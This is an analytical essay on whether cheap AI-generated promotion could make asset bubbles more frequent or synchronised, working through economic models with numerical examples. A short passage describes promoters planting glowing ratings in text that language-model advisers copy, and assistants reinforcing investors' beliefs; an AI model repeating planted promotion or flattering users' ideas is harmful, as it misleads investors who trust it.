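# Cheap AI marketing and speculative manias: could it make bubbles more frequent and more synchronised?

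## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A speculative mania, or bubble, forms when buyers who expect to resell at a higher price push an asset's price well above its fundamental value. Fundamental value is what the asset is worth based on the income its owner can expect from it, such as rent from a house or dividends (the part of a company's profit paid out to shareholders) from a share. The usual examples are the Dutch tulip boom of the 1630s, the American share boom of the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

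Manias have generally had promoters. A promoter is anyone who gains when others buy an asset and who spends effort or money to get them to buy, such as a broker on commission or the early holder of a crypto token. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request, has made promotion much cheaper. The worry is that bubbles will therefore become more frequent, and that more of them will rise and fall together.

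### From a cheap message to a mania

The worry depends on six steps, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. AI cuts the cost of promotion.
2. The messages persuade people.
3. Persuaded people buy the asset.
4. Their buying moves the price.
5. The rising price draws in more buyers.
6. The resulting booms are large, frequent or simultaneous enough to matter.

The saving comes mostly from optimised marketing, in which software automatically tests and adjusts a promotion's wording, images, timing and audience to raise response. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, describes the same process in propaganda, where AI produces many stylistic variants of one story, automated accounts spread them, and the operators monitor which do well and adjust accordingly. Marketers track the conversion rate, the share of people seeing a message who take the intended action, such as buying.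 If a message costs 10 cents and one reader in 1,000 buys, each buyer costs the promoter $100. At 1 cent a message, each buyer costs $10, so many promotions that used to lose money become profitable. But rivals' messages become cheaper too, and if the extra messages crowd one another out until only one reader in 10,000 buys, the cost per buyer returns to $100.

Persuasion can also succeed without affecting market prices. *Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) describes a Russian fraud campaign that ran about 770 AI-generated Facebook ads in under a month to lure people into crypto scams. When the investment is fake, the thief keeps the money and no real asset's price rises.

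People who buy in a real market because of an advertisement are noise traders, meaning they trade on sentiment or error rather than on information about value. Better-informed investors may sell to them, in which case the price hardly moves. Formal models differ on when that happens.

Shoppers buy fewer apples when the price rises, but *Irrational Intelligence* (Baranes, 2025) points out that a rising price can attract more buyers to a financial asset. This response separates a mania from a pump-and-dump, the old fraud of buying an asset, promoting it to raise its price, and selling to those who responded. Some of the buying in a mania is herding, which means following other investors' actions and giving one's own information little or no weight. The economist Robert Shiller, in *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), defines a bubble as a situation in which news of price increases spurs enthusiasm,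 which spreads "by psychological contagion from person to person" and amplifies stories that might justify the increase. On this account, stories help sustain a boom throughout its rise, so a cheap supply of plausible ones could matter long after the first advertisement.

Any count of bubbles needs a minimum size. A thousand tiny crypto tokens that soared and collapsed in an afternoon would make bubbles more frequent by any literal count, but they wouldn't affect banks. Systemic risk, the risk that losses spread through lenders and markets and damage the wider economy, is a much stricter threshold.

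### Who has made the argument

The parts of this argument are easier to find than the whole. Gensler (2023), *Isaac Newton to AI*, a speech by the then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, contains two of them. The first is that AI allows "narrowcasting", a different message for each person, which fraudsters can use to target personal vulnerabilities. The second is that AI "could promote herding", because many investors would receive the same signal from one underlying model. Gensler does not connect the two. He discusses individual messages in relation to fraud and conflicts of interest, and his passage on herding does not mention promoters.

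Two months later, the computer scientist Michael Wellman came closer to the marketing version of the claim. He wrote in his *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (2023) that AI makes market manipulation more effective, "with lower cost and risk of detection", and that he expects manipulators to use it to amplify pump-and-dump messages. He also reported that in his group's studies, evading detection weakened the manipulation, which complicates applying his argument directly to bubbles. On cost alone, Wojtowicz notes in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* the concern that governments and firms will be able to manipulate beliefs at unprecedented scale "at virtually no cost".

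Chancellor's newspaper column *Social media explains why markets keep going crazy* makes the claim about frequency most plainly. Chancellor observes that investors avoided technology shares for years after the dot-com crash but came back almost at once after the crash of 2022. Chancellor argues that loose money was not the main cause, because the US central bank held its interest rate above 5% from May 2023 to September 2024 while shares climbed. The column instead blames social networks, which have created "ideal conditions for herding behaviour", and trading apps that make speculation effortless, but it does not discuss AI-written marketing. Its evidence is a single quick rebound, which Chancellor also attributes to excitement about AI and leftover pandemic cash.

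Beall and colleagues make the strongest claim, writing that AI-enabled market manipulation is "already well underway". Their main cases are the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when customers withdrew more than $42 billion in a day, and a fake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup over £20 million. Neither case is a bubble, since the first was a bank run that followed posts by people who appeared to be depositors, and the second was a theft. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports that financial authorities, including the Financial Stability Board, have also issued warnings about AI and stability.

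### Promotion and shared advice

Much of what people write about AI and bubbles isn't about marketing. Baranes argues that few companies can build market-predicting software, that all of it learns from the same price histories, and that it may therefore recommend the same purchase to everyone at once. Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, worry about "vibe trading", in which amateurs carry out a chatbot's strategy without much thought. Paperjam reports that they fear "correlated strategies derived from similar model training data". David Trainer, who runs an AI-based research firm, told Institutional Investor that investors' views ceasing to be independent is "what causes manias and bubbles".

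All three describe shared-model herding, in which investors act alike because they consult the same AI model, without watching one another. Gensler also uses "herding" in this sense. Vereckey explains it as people responding similarly because they rely on the same information.

The practical difference lies in which way the push goes. A promoter wants people to buy, and to buy one particular thing. An adviser with no stake may tell everyone to sell, or to wait, or to hold a bit of everything. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Investors who adopted it shifted towards index funds, which hold a whole market, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual shares. Advice like that may be very uniform, and it takes money away from the single hot stock.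 (If enough people followed it, it might lift every share in the index a little, which is a different problem.)

A promoter can also reach investors through the AI tools that advise them. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study in which language models copied analysts' ratings from the text they were given. A promoter who gets a glowing rating into that text can have the model repeat it in neutral-sounding language. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, note that an assistant presented with an investment idea may challenge it, qualify it or reinforce it. A promoter needs only reinforcement. The audience is receptive. In a survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of 18- to 40-year-olds who invest or are thinking of it, 56% trusted AI tools and 29% trusted social media influencers, according to International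 Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*.

The two mechanisms may also differ in how much damage they can do. Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) list a "model monoculture" among four systemic vulnerabilities and class fraud and scams as non-systemic consequences. If that classification is right, dishonest promotion can hurt many people without endangering the financial system.

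### Two meanings of "synchronised"

Synchronisation within an asset means that many investors buy or sell the same asset at the same time, as when amateur traders gathered on Reddit during the pandemic to push up GameStop shares. Synchronisation across assets means that booms and busts in different assets or countries coincide. An example is the "Everything Bubble" of the pandemic period, which Chancellor describes as running from contemporary art to shell companies set up to buy other businesses. Chancellor attributes it to very easy money and government handouts, which reached all those markets together.

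The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure is a standard way to gauge how much investors crowd into one asset. It compares the share of traders in one stock who are buying with the share who are buying across all stocks. If half of all traders are buyers this quarter but 70% of those trading one company are, the measure is 20 points minus the gap expected by chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applies it to live trading by AI agents. The measure is of little use for testing whether booms in different assets coincide, so researchers have to compare the dates of booms in many markets.

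Cheap promotion could easily produce the crowding without the coincidence, so evidence of the first is not evidence of the second, even though both look like everyone moving together. Promoters compete for investors' money, and $1,000 that goes into a crypto token cannot also go into a mining share. A lasting fall in the cost of messages raises the general level of promotion but does not determine when any asset booms. A decent argument on the other side is that advertisements for investments probably attract more buyers when markets are already rising, so promoters of quite different assets would spend most heavily at the same times. Promotion would then amplify a common upswing that something else had started.

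### Why economists cannot agree that a bubble is under way

In the simplest textbook model, a share's price equals its fundamental value, which Shiller writes as

$$P_t = E_t \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{D_{t+k}}{(1+r)^{k+1}}$$

Here $P_t$ is the price today, $D_{t+k}$ is the dividend $k$ periods from now, $r$ is the return investors require, and $E_t$ marks an expectation formed on what the public knows today. Nobody observes these expectations. A share that will pay $5 next year, with a required return of 8%, is worth $100 if dividends grow by 3% a year for ever and $200 if they grow by 5.5%. An enthusiast and a sceptic can therefore disagree by a factor of two about what the share is worth, because of growth forecasts that neither can check for a decade.

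Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen, thinks people should stop using the word "bubble". "The word bubble drives me nuts, frankly," he said in an interview replayed in *Are we in an AI bubble?* (Guo, 2026). He defines a bubble strictly, as an irrational strong price increase "that implies a predictable strong decline". He complains that the media find someone who predicted the last crash and never check that person's other predictions. He told WNIN (2013) that ten correct calls in a row would be convincing. Shiller replied that someone who lived long enough could probably manage that.

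Greenwood, Shleifer and You took up the challenge in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017) by searching US data from 1928 for industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. In the other 19 they did not. Health shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. Average returns after a run-up roughly matched the market's, so Fama is right that a steep rise alone does not predict poor returns.

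The chance of a crash, however, rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. Greenwood and colleagues could improve their forecast of returns with other signs, such as jumps in volatility, heavy issuance of new shares and unusually large gains for young companies, but they still could not identify the peak. When a crash did come, prices peaked on average six months after the industry first met their criteria, at a level 30% higher.

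Shiller adds a statistical reason for the stalemate. Tests for predictable day-to-day price changes find almost none, which seems to favour Fama, but they would also find almost none if slow-moving fads drove prices. Suppose an index stands 50% above its value and takes ten years to come back. The correction lowers returns by about 4% a year, or less than two hundredths of a percent per trading day, which is hard to detect among ordinary daily swings of around 1%. More frequent data helps little, because detecting such a slow correction requires more decades of data.

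In late 2026, economists were still unsure whether AI companies' shares were in a bubble. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that the economist Owen Lamont said "not yet" in January but put the chance of a bubble at 70% in November. Lamont has been early before. He called the market overvalued in research in 1996, before the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, doubled, as he recalled to Fortune (2026). In a conversation published as Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, Paul Krugman was "surprisingly uncertain" and Jared Bernstein settled on "probably a bubble". Measures of share valuation also give conflicting results. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) shows share prices well down relative to forecast earnings, while the S&P 500 remained very expensive relative to its average earnings over the past ten years.

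Knowing whether these shares are overpriced would reveal little about the effect of cheap marketing. Excitement about AI can lead investors to overpay for AI companies even if they never read an AI-written advertisement, just as investors overpaid for internet companies. A crash would not prove that there had been a bubble either. Research described in Randall (2026), *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, finds that a correction could be severe whether today's valuations are rational or speculative.

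### Which evidence can test which step

| Step | Evidence that can test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts the cost of promotion | Promoters' spending and response records | Whether rival messages cancel the gain |
| Messages persuade | Randomised experiments with AI-written, human-written and no messages | Whether the effect lasts until people spend their own money |
| Persuaded people buy | Trading accounts, matched to the messages each investor saw | Who would have bought anyway |
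| Buying moves the price | Prices of promoted assets against similar unpromoted ones | Whether promoters pick assets that were about to rise |
| Rising prices draw in more buyers | Laboratory markets; records of who bought late and why | Whether small stakes in a laboratory resemble real savings |
| Booms are large, frequent or simultaneous | Long price histories across many assets and countries | Whether credit, technology or promotion caused them |

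The great advantage of laboratory markets is that the experimenter sets the dividends, so everyone knows the fundamental value and the dispute between Fama and Shiller does not arise. Surveys of exposure are much weaker evidence. In an FCA survey (2026), a third of UK adults said that in the past year they had seen an investment promotion they believed used AI. This suggests such promotions are common, if people can recognise them, but does not show whether anyone bought.

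Frequency is the hardest part to test. Greenwood and colleagues' US industry data contain 21 crashes in about 84 years, or one every four years, and only about four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If crashes arrived independently, the chance of two or more in four years would be about 26% at an unchanged rate and 59% at double the rate. A doubling could therefore easily go unseen, and four quiet years would not rule one out. Crashes do not arrive independently, however. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment all count as separate run-ups in the late 1990s, though all four belonged to the dot-com boom. Whether that makes one bubble or four depends on how finely the researcher divides the market.

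## What theories of bubbles predict if persuasion gets cheaper

A few years of data cannot show whether the frequency of bubbles has changed, so much of the case rests on theory. Economists have built several models of how prices depart from fundamental value. Few mention advertising, but each contains something a promoter could change, such as what the first buyers do or how readily a story spreads. Cheaper persuasion raises prices in some models, lowers them in others, and in a few only makes things happen faster.

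### Copying the people in front

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something that costs 50 cents and is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing. Each person has a private hint about its value and sees what everyone before them chose, but not their hints.

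Suppose the hints are right 60% of the time. The first person follows their own hint. If that person buys and the second also has a good hint, the second buys too. If the second has a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the second tosses a coin. Once both have bought, the third should buy even with a bad hint, because the two purchases outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third purchase, and everyone from the fourth onwards copies too. This is an informational cascade, in which it makes sense for people to follow the others whatever their own information.

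If the thing is in fact worthless, there is a 28% chance that the first two people both buy and start a wrong cascade. There is a 48% chance that both decline, which starts a correct one. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree and the third person starts afresh. With $p$ for the reliability of a hint, the chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms is

$$\frac{(2-p)(1-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)} = \frac{0.56}{1.52} \approx 0.37$$

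One person acting alone would be wrong 40% of the time, and a crowd of a million would be wrong only slightly less often. If the first thousand people had pooled their hints, they would almost never have been wrong.

A promoter who understood this would concentrate on the start of the queue. Suppose the promoter of a worthless asset stages the first purchase and everyone takes it as genuine. The second person then has a 70% chance of buying, made up of a 40% chance of having a misleading good hint and a 30% chance of having a bad hint but buying on the coin toss. If they don't buy, the process starts again, with the usual 37% chance that the asset catches on. One fake purchase thus raises the overall chance of the asset catching on from 37% to 81%, and two make it certain.

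Staging the first purchase works much less well if buyers suspect it even slightly. A second person with a bad hint then trusts the hint instead of tossing a coin, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 81% to 53%. If buyers ignore the first purchase, it returns to 37%. Cheap fakery could therefore become less effective once people know how common it is. It could also do harm by making honest research harder. If hints are right only 55% of the time, wrong cascades form 43% of the time even without staging.

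There are two reasons not to read too much into these numbers. First, people in the model observe each other's actions, not their words, so a promoter needs to produce visible buying or a convincing imitation of it, not just a glowing post. Second, cascades are fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public announcement, even if slightly less reliable than a single person's hint, can break a cascade that millions have joined, because the people who joined it added no information. With hints that are right 75% of the time, the chance of a correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81% without announcements, 86% with one announcement per thousand people on average, and 98% with ten. Cheap communication therefore helps an asset's critics as well as its promoters, at least if the critics have real information and people can recognise it.

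A bigger objection is that the price in this model never moves. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $100 or nothing, and its price starts at $50. After one purchase by someone whose hints are right 60% of the time, a fair price is $60. After two such purchases, it is about $69. A third trader with an unfavourable hint now values the share at $60 and sells, whereas the third person in the original model would have bought. This example leaves out dealers' margins and assumes the price adjusts at once. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, prove more generally that price adjustments prevent herding when traders are unsure only about how a shock affects an asset's value. Experimenters have since tested this in laboratory markets.

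Herding returns if traders are also unsure whether there has been a shock at all, but it need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made by a herd. Avery and Zemsky find that herding can significantly misprice an asset for a while if traders are also unsure how well informed the others are. Cheap, expert-sounding text seems most likely to worsen this third kind of uncertainty. If a thousand people sound as though they have done their research, it is hard to tell whether a wave of buying comes from good research or from one promoter's script.

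### Noise traders, and how alike they are

Everyone in a cascade reasons correctly. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, instead let a fraction $\mu$ of investors be noise traders who misjudge next period's price. Two assets pay identical, certain dividends. Anyone can exchange the first for $1 at any time, so it always costs $1. The second exists in fixed quantity and ought to cost $1 as well. It doesn't, because each investor must eventually sell it to a new generation that includes new noise traders, whose mood nobody can predict. Its price is

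$$P_t = 1 + \frac{\mu(m_t-\bar m)}{1+r} + \frac{\mu \bar m}{r} - \frac{2\gamma\mu^2\sigma^2}{r(1+r)^2}$$

Here $m_t$ is the noise traders' current error, $\bar m$ and $\sigma^2$ are its average and variance, $r$ is the interest rate, and $\gamma$ measures how much investors dislike risk.

Suppose noise traders are 20% of the market and the interest rate is 5%. If one generation of them overestimates the next price by 2 cents more than usual, the price rises by about 0.4 cents. If every generation overestimates it by 2 cents, the third term adds 8 cents. A permanent campaign therefore raises the price 21 times as much as a single burst of the same strength, but it leaves the asset permanently slightly overpriced, with no boom and no crash. Because the last term is negative, promotion that makes opinion more erratic without making it more hopeful lowers the average price, as people want compensation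 for the added volatility.

Short selling is the obvious check on all this. A short seller borrows an asset, sells it, and buys it back later to return it, profiting if the price falls. But this is risky even when the asset is overpriced. Someone who shorts a share worth $50 at $100 and watches it climb to $200 has lost $100 a share on paper, and may have to close the position before the price collapses. Fear of such losses is central to De Long and colleagues' model. Rational investors know exactly how confused the noise traders are today, but bet only modestly against them because the noise traders may be even more confused tomorrow.

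Two of the model's conditions limit what cheap marketing could do. The fear matters only when noise traders' moods last at least as long as rational investors can wait. A promotion that fades in an afternoon shouldn't much worry a fund that can hold its position for a year. The errors also have to be market-wide. If people make unrelated mistakes about many small assets, arbitrageurs can spread their bets and remove the mispricing at little risk, provided they can short the assets.

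The model takes the extreme case in which all noise traders make the same error at the same time. In general, suppose there are $N$ of them, each one's demand has variance $s^2$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$. The variance of their average demand is

$$s^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right]$$

If a million traders err independently, this variance is one millionth of $s^2$, so their mistakes cancel and hardly affect the price. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.01, the variance is about a hundredth of $s^2$, or 10,000 times larger. The typical swing in demand is the square root of the variance, so it is 100 times larger. With that correlation, going from a million traders to a billion would change almost nothing, since the $\rho$ term does not shrink.

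So the number of people promoters persuade matters less than whether they persuade them of the same thing. A correlation of 0.01 would arise if 100 promoters acted independently and had equal followings that did whatever they were told. With 200 such promoters, the correlation would be 0.005 and the variance would halve. Personalised wording doesn't change this by itself, because a million differently worded messages recommending one share still produce a million buyers of that share.

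Milton Friedman argued that people who trade on mistaken beliefs lose money and leave the market. De Long and colleagues show that these "noise traders" can earn higher average returns than rational investors if they are moderately optimistic, because they hold more of the asset that their own trading has made risky, though they bear enough extra risk to be worse off. In their model, if dividends are certain and newcomers copy whichever group recently earned more, noise traders dwindle when their share of investors is below a threshold and take over the market when it is above. A burst of cheap marketing could in principle push their share past that threshold, after which it would grow without further marketing. But if newcomers consider risk as well as returns, noise traders tend to die out, and promoters have to keep recruiting new ones.

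### Stories that spread

Why should people's errors be correlated at all? The usual answer is that they share the same biases. Pedersen (2022), in *Game On*, has a shorter one: "people talk". This is also Shiller's view of manias, and the standard epidemic model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, gives it an exact form. Let $S$ be the share of the population who have not yet taken up a story and $I$ the share who are currently spreading it. Then

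$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \delta I$$

where $\beta$ is how fast believers convert the people they meet and $\delta$ is how fast believers lose interest. Early on, each believer recruits $R = \beta/\delta$ others before giving up.

If $R$ is below 1, the story spreads widely only with advertising. A promoter who pays for 1,000 buyers gets $1{,}000R$ more from their recommendations, then $1{,}000R^2$ from theirs, and so on, for a total of $1{,}000/(1-R)$. That is 5,000 buyers when $R$ is 0.8, 10,000 when it is 0.9 and 100,000 when it is 0.99. Halving the cost of advertising lets the promoter pay for 2,000 buyers on the same budget, which at $R = 0.8$ also yields 10,000. A small increase in how readily buyers pass the story on therefore adds as many buyers as a large cut in the cost of advertising, and it adds more the closer $R$ already is to 1.

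When $R$ is above 1, the story spreads by itself until few new people are left to recruit. With $R$ at 1.5, it reaches about 58% of the population. In a city of a million, starting with 1,000 buyers instead of 10 brings the boom forward by roughly 11 rounds of recruitment but hardly changes its final size. Advertising is therefore most valuable for stories that would otherwise die out, since it mostly affects the timing of a true mania.

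Optimised marketing may increase the number of first buyers without raising $R$. Software that tests advertisements for their conversion rate selects the ones that make a stranger buy, which are not necessarily the ones that make buyers tell other people. Buyers may also be keener to mention their profits than the advertisement. A promoter could test for sharing instead, which would be more worrying. Meanwhile, a larger number of competing stories should make people drop each one sooner, which raises $\delta$. If $\beta$ and $\delta$ both double, $R$ stays the same and so does the number of people the story reaches, but everything happens twice as fast, so a mania that would have taken two years takes one. Bubbles could then become more frequent without growing larger, if investors were ready for the next story sooner.

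The epidemic model assumes that everybody is equally connected, which is a poor description of social media. In Pedersen's model, naive investors hold a view that is a weighted average of their own previous view and those of the people they follow. "Fanatics" listen only to themselves, so their views never change. Rational investors listen to everyone once, work out the truth, and then also stop changing their minds, so they look as stubborn as the fanatics.

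His worked example has five equally wealthy people. An influencer gives 70% weight to his own last opinion, 20% to a fanatic and 10% to a rational investor. Two followers each give 40% to their own opinion, 40% to the influencer, and 10% each to the fanatic and the rational investor. The rational investor values the uncertain part of the company at $400 and the fanatic at $500. As the talk goes round, the price settles at $457.80. If the influencer then moves 10 points of his attention from the rational investor to the fanatic, the price goes up by another $15.60. If one of the followers does the same, it goes up by $3.30. The difference comes from a sum that Pedersen calls the echo matrix,

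$$(I-A)^{-1} = I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $A$ records how much naive investors listen to one another and $I$ is the identity matrix. It is the network version of $1/(1-R)$, counting the effect on a person, on that person's followers, on their followers, and so on.

Two features of this model matter for cheap persuasion. First, naive investors do not notice when they are hearing the same opinion many times by different routes, so a promoter can exploit them by rewording one claim repeatedly and posting it from many accounts. Second, the fanatic gains influence through persistence, which used to require a person committed to the view, whereas software can repeat it for years at almost no cost.

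If everyone's messages become more effective, the influencer might give 40% weight to the fanatic and 20% to the rational investor, twice as much as before in each case. He still ends up two thirds of the way towards the fanatic's view, but he gets there faster, closing 60% of the remaining gap in each round instead of 30%. As in the epidemic model, better persuasion by everyone affects how fast opinions change more than where they settle. An advantage for one side would change where they settle, but apart from having more to gain, promoters have no obvious advantage over honest analysts with the same tools.

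### Why disagreement can raise prices

In the network model, persuasion works by bringing people round to one view. In another family of models, prices rise because people disagree. The economist Edward Miller pointed out in 1977 that if nobody can sell short, someone who thinks an asset is worthless can only decline to buy it, so the price reflects the views of those who like it. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, added that an investor may pay more than the asset currently seems worth to anyone, because someone else may value it more next year.

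A small numerical case shows how this can happen. A share pays $1 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and everybody values a dollar next year at 75 cents today. Two groups of investors disagree about how good and bad years follow each other:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good year after a bad one | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a good year after a good one | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Worth after a bad year, if held for ever | $1.33 | $1.45 |
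| Worth after a good year, if held for ever | $1.22 | $1.91 |

With short selling forbidden and both groups able to buy all the shares, the price after a bad year is $1.85, which is 40 cents more than anyone would pay if they had to keep the share. Group A buys because it expects an even chance of a good year, after which it would collect a $1 dividend and sell to group B, by then the more hopeful group, for $2.08. The share is therefore worth $0.75 \times [\tfrac12 \times 1.85 + \tfrac12 \times (1 + 2.08)]$ to group A, which is again $1.85.

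If a promoter sends everyone the same message and persuades group A to adopt group B's opinions, the price after a bad year falls to $1.45. It falls even though group B values the share more highly than group A did in both good years and bad, because there is no longer anybody to sell to at a profit. A uniform message can still raise the price, but only if it makes everyone more hopeful than group B was, by enough to make up for the lost speculation.

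A promoter who targets messages could instead tell group A that struggling companies recover, and group B that successful ones keep succeeding. If group A's estimate of the chance of a good year after a bad one rises from 1/2 to 2/3 while group B's views don't change, the price after a bad year rises to $2.13, though nobody would pay more than $1.60 to hold the share for ever. Part of the increase is ordinary optimism, but the gap between the price and the highest long-term valuation also widens, from about 40 cents to 53.

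Whether real promotion divides people like this depends on how persuasion works. In *Persuasion in Finance* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer contrast two accounts. In the traditional one, advertisements supply useful information, which should bring informed people's beliefs closer together. In the other, advertisers find out what their audience already believes and fit the message to it. Mullainathan and Shleifer examined financial advertisements in *Money* and *Business Week* during the internet bubble and found that the content broadly fitted the second account. A magazine has to print the same advertisement for all its readers, but an advertiser who can address each reader separately can appeal to opposite beliefs on the same day. In the Harrison and Kreps model, that is about the most a promoter could do to inflate prices.

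The disagreement need not be large for a bubble to form. Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and speculative bubbles*, trace the disagreement to overconfidence and find that the bubble can be significant even when small differences of belief are enough to make people trade. Heavy trading and volatile prices accompany the bubble. They also find that a tax on each trade can greatly reduce speculative trading when other trading costs are low, but has little effect on the bubble's size.

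The supply of the asset matters more. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) models shares that insiders cannot sell until a lock-up agreement ends. The model predicts that the bubble shrinks as more shares become available, and that the price drops on the day the lock-up ends, which is consistent with what happened to internet companies. A promoter therefore does best with an asset in short supply. But success also tempts issuers to create more of the asset or a close substitute, which costs almost nothing for crypto tokens. Cheap issuance therefore helps produce small bubbles but works against large ones.

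Some field evidence suggests that communication can both get news into prices faster and encourage excessive trading. Hirshleifer, Peng and Wang, in *News Diffusion in Social Networks and Stock Market Reactions*, compared earnings announcements by American companies in counties with more and less central positions in social networks. Prices reacted more strongly at first to news from the better-connected counties and drifted less afterwards, so they reflected the news sooner. Trading volume was also higher and stayed high for longer, which Hirshleifer and colleagues read as a sign of diverging opinion and excessive trading. Earnings are real news, though, so paid promotion may not improve prices in the same way.

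Free and easy short selling would remove most of these effects. Group B would sell short at $1.85 a share it thinks is worth $1.45, and the selling would bring the price down. Cheap persuasion should therefore matter mainly in assets that are hard or dangerous to short. Short sellers can also use cheap messages to publish reasons to sell, but there are fewer short sellers than buyers. Anyone with a phone can buy a share and then promote it, whereas shorting it takes a lender, collateral and a willingness to risk large losses, so cheaper persuasion probably helps buyers more.

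### Knowing it is a bubble and staying in

Professional investors often recognise a bubble and buy anyway. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explain why in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). In their model, rational traders realise one after another that the price is too high, but none knows how many others already have. No single trader can burst the bubble. It ends when enough of them have sold, so each has a reason to hold while the price climbs and try to sell just before the rest.

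Suppose these traders become aware of the bubble at an even rate over ten months, and the bubble bursts once 30% of them have sold. If each sold on noticing, the bubble would last three months after the first trader noticed it. It lasts longer because they wait before selling. If they all noticed within a single month, the bubble would burst after nine days plus however long they chose to wait. They would also have less reason to wait, because they would know that the others were about to sell.

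Synchronisation can help correct prices. If millions of investors read on the same morning, in the output of the same AI model, that a share was overpriced, they could sell together and end a bubble that had survived their separate private doubts. Herding on a shared model can therefore shorten a mania as well as start one. A public event can also coordinate sellers, even when it contains little news, by giving them the common date they lack. Promotion aimed at individuals might instead prolong a bubble. If reassuring messages reach each investor just as they begin to doubt, investors could recognise the overpricing over a longer period, which would give everyone more time to ride the bubble.

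Pedersen gets a similar pattern from different assumptions. In his model, short-term traders understand how a story will travel through the network, so they buy the asset while the story is spreading quickly and bet against the asset once that slows and the price is far too high. Their early purchases push the price up sooner. A marketing campaign with predictable effects would attract such traders, whose money would add to whatever the advertisements had brought in.

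### A contest for attention

None of these models has promoters competing with one another. Economists have a standard model for contests of that kind, which they also apply to lobbying. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose $n$ promoters, each with a different asset to sell, compete for a fixed sum $V$ that investors will put into promoted assets. Each pays $F$ to enter and $c$ for every message, and gets a share of $V$ equal to their share of all the messages. A promoter who sends $x_i$ messages earns

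$$V\,\frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_n} - c\,x_i - F$$

Each chooses the most profitable number of messages given what the others are doing. Since all face the same costs, all choose the same number, $x = V(n-1)/(cn^2)$. Spending per promoter is $cx = V(n-1)/n^2$, from which $c$ has disappeared. If messages cost a tenth as much, everyone sends ten times as many, spends the same money and ends up with the same share. What is left for each promoter before the entry cost is $V/n^2$. Others keep entering until this equals $F$, which happens when

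$$n = \sqrt{V/F}$$

| | Promoters | Money each attracts | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ = $1 million, $F$ = $10,000, messages at 10 cents | 10 | $100,000 | 9 million |
| Messages fall to 1 cent | 10 | $100,000 | 90 million |
| Entry cost also falls to $100 | 100 | $10,000 | 99 million |
| Investors' money also rises to $4 million | 200 | $20,000 | 398 million |

When messages get cheaper, promoters therefore send many more of them, but the number of bubbles doesn't rise. Cheaper entry, where AI also makes the logo, the website and the asset itself, leads to more episodes but makes each one smaller. In the table, a hundredfold fall in the entry cost gives ten times as many promotions, each a tenth of the size.

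The result depends on everybody having the same tools. If one promoter pays 1 cent a message and another still pays 10, the first takes ten elevenths of the money. Early adopters of a new technology can therefore draw a large crowd into one asset, but they lose this advantage as rivals catch up. On this reasoning, the main danger would be synchronisation within an asset while the technology is new.

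### Is the prize fixed?

Most of this assumes that the prize, $V$, is fixed. The argument is that people have limited time and money, so a thousand extra messages mostly take attention from other messages. Time and money are surely limited, and this restricts what promoters can win from each other. But promoters as a group could still gain by taking attention from accurate sources, such as newspapers, sceptical friends and advice about index funds. Attention was fixed in Pedersen's example too, yet moving a tenth of the influencer's attention from the rational investor to the fanatic raised the price by $15.60.

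The money to be made from people's attention can also grow because each minute of it yields more. Better messages might persuade a larger share of people to buy, rising prices bring in first-time investors, and easy credit lets buyers invest borrowed money. The amount can also shrink if people learn to distrust anything that looks like an investment tip.

The money each promoter attracts is $V/n = \sqrt{VF}$, so if the entry cost $F$ falls by a factor of 100, the prize $V$ has to rise by a factor of 100 to keep the average episode as large as before. Better copywriting seems unlikely to raise the prize that much. The prediction that episodes will become more frequent and smaller on average is therefore fairly robust, even if $V$ is not fixed.

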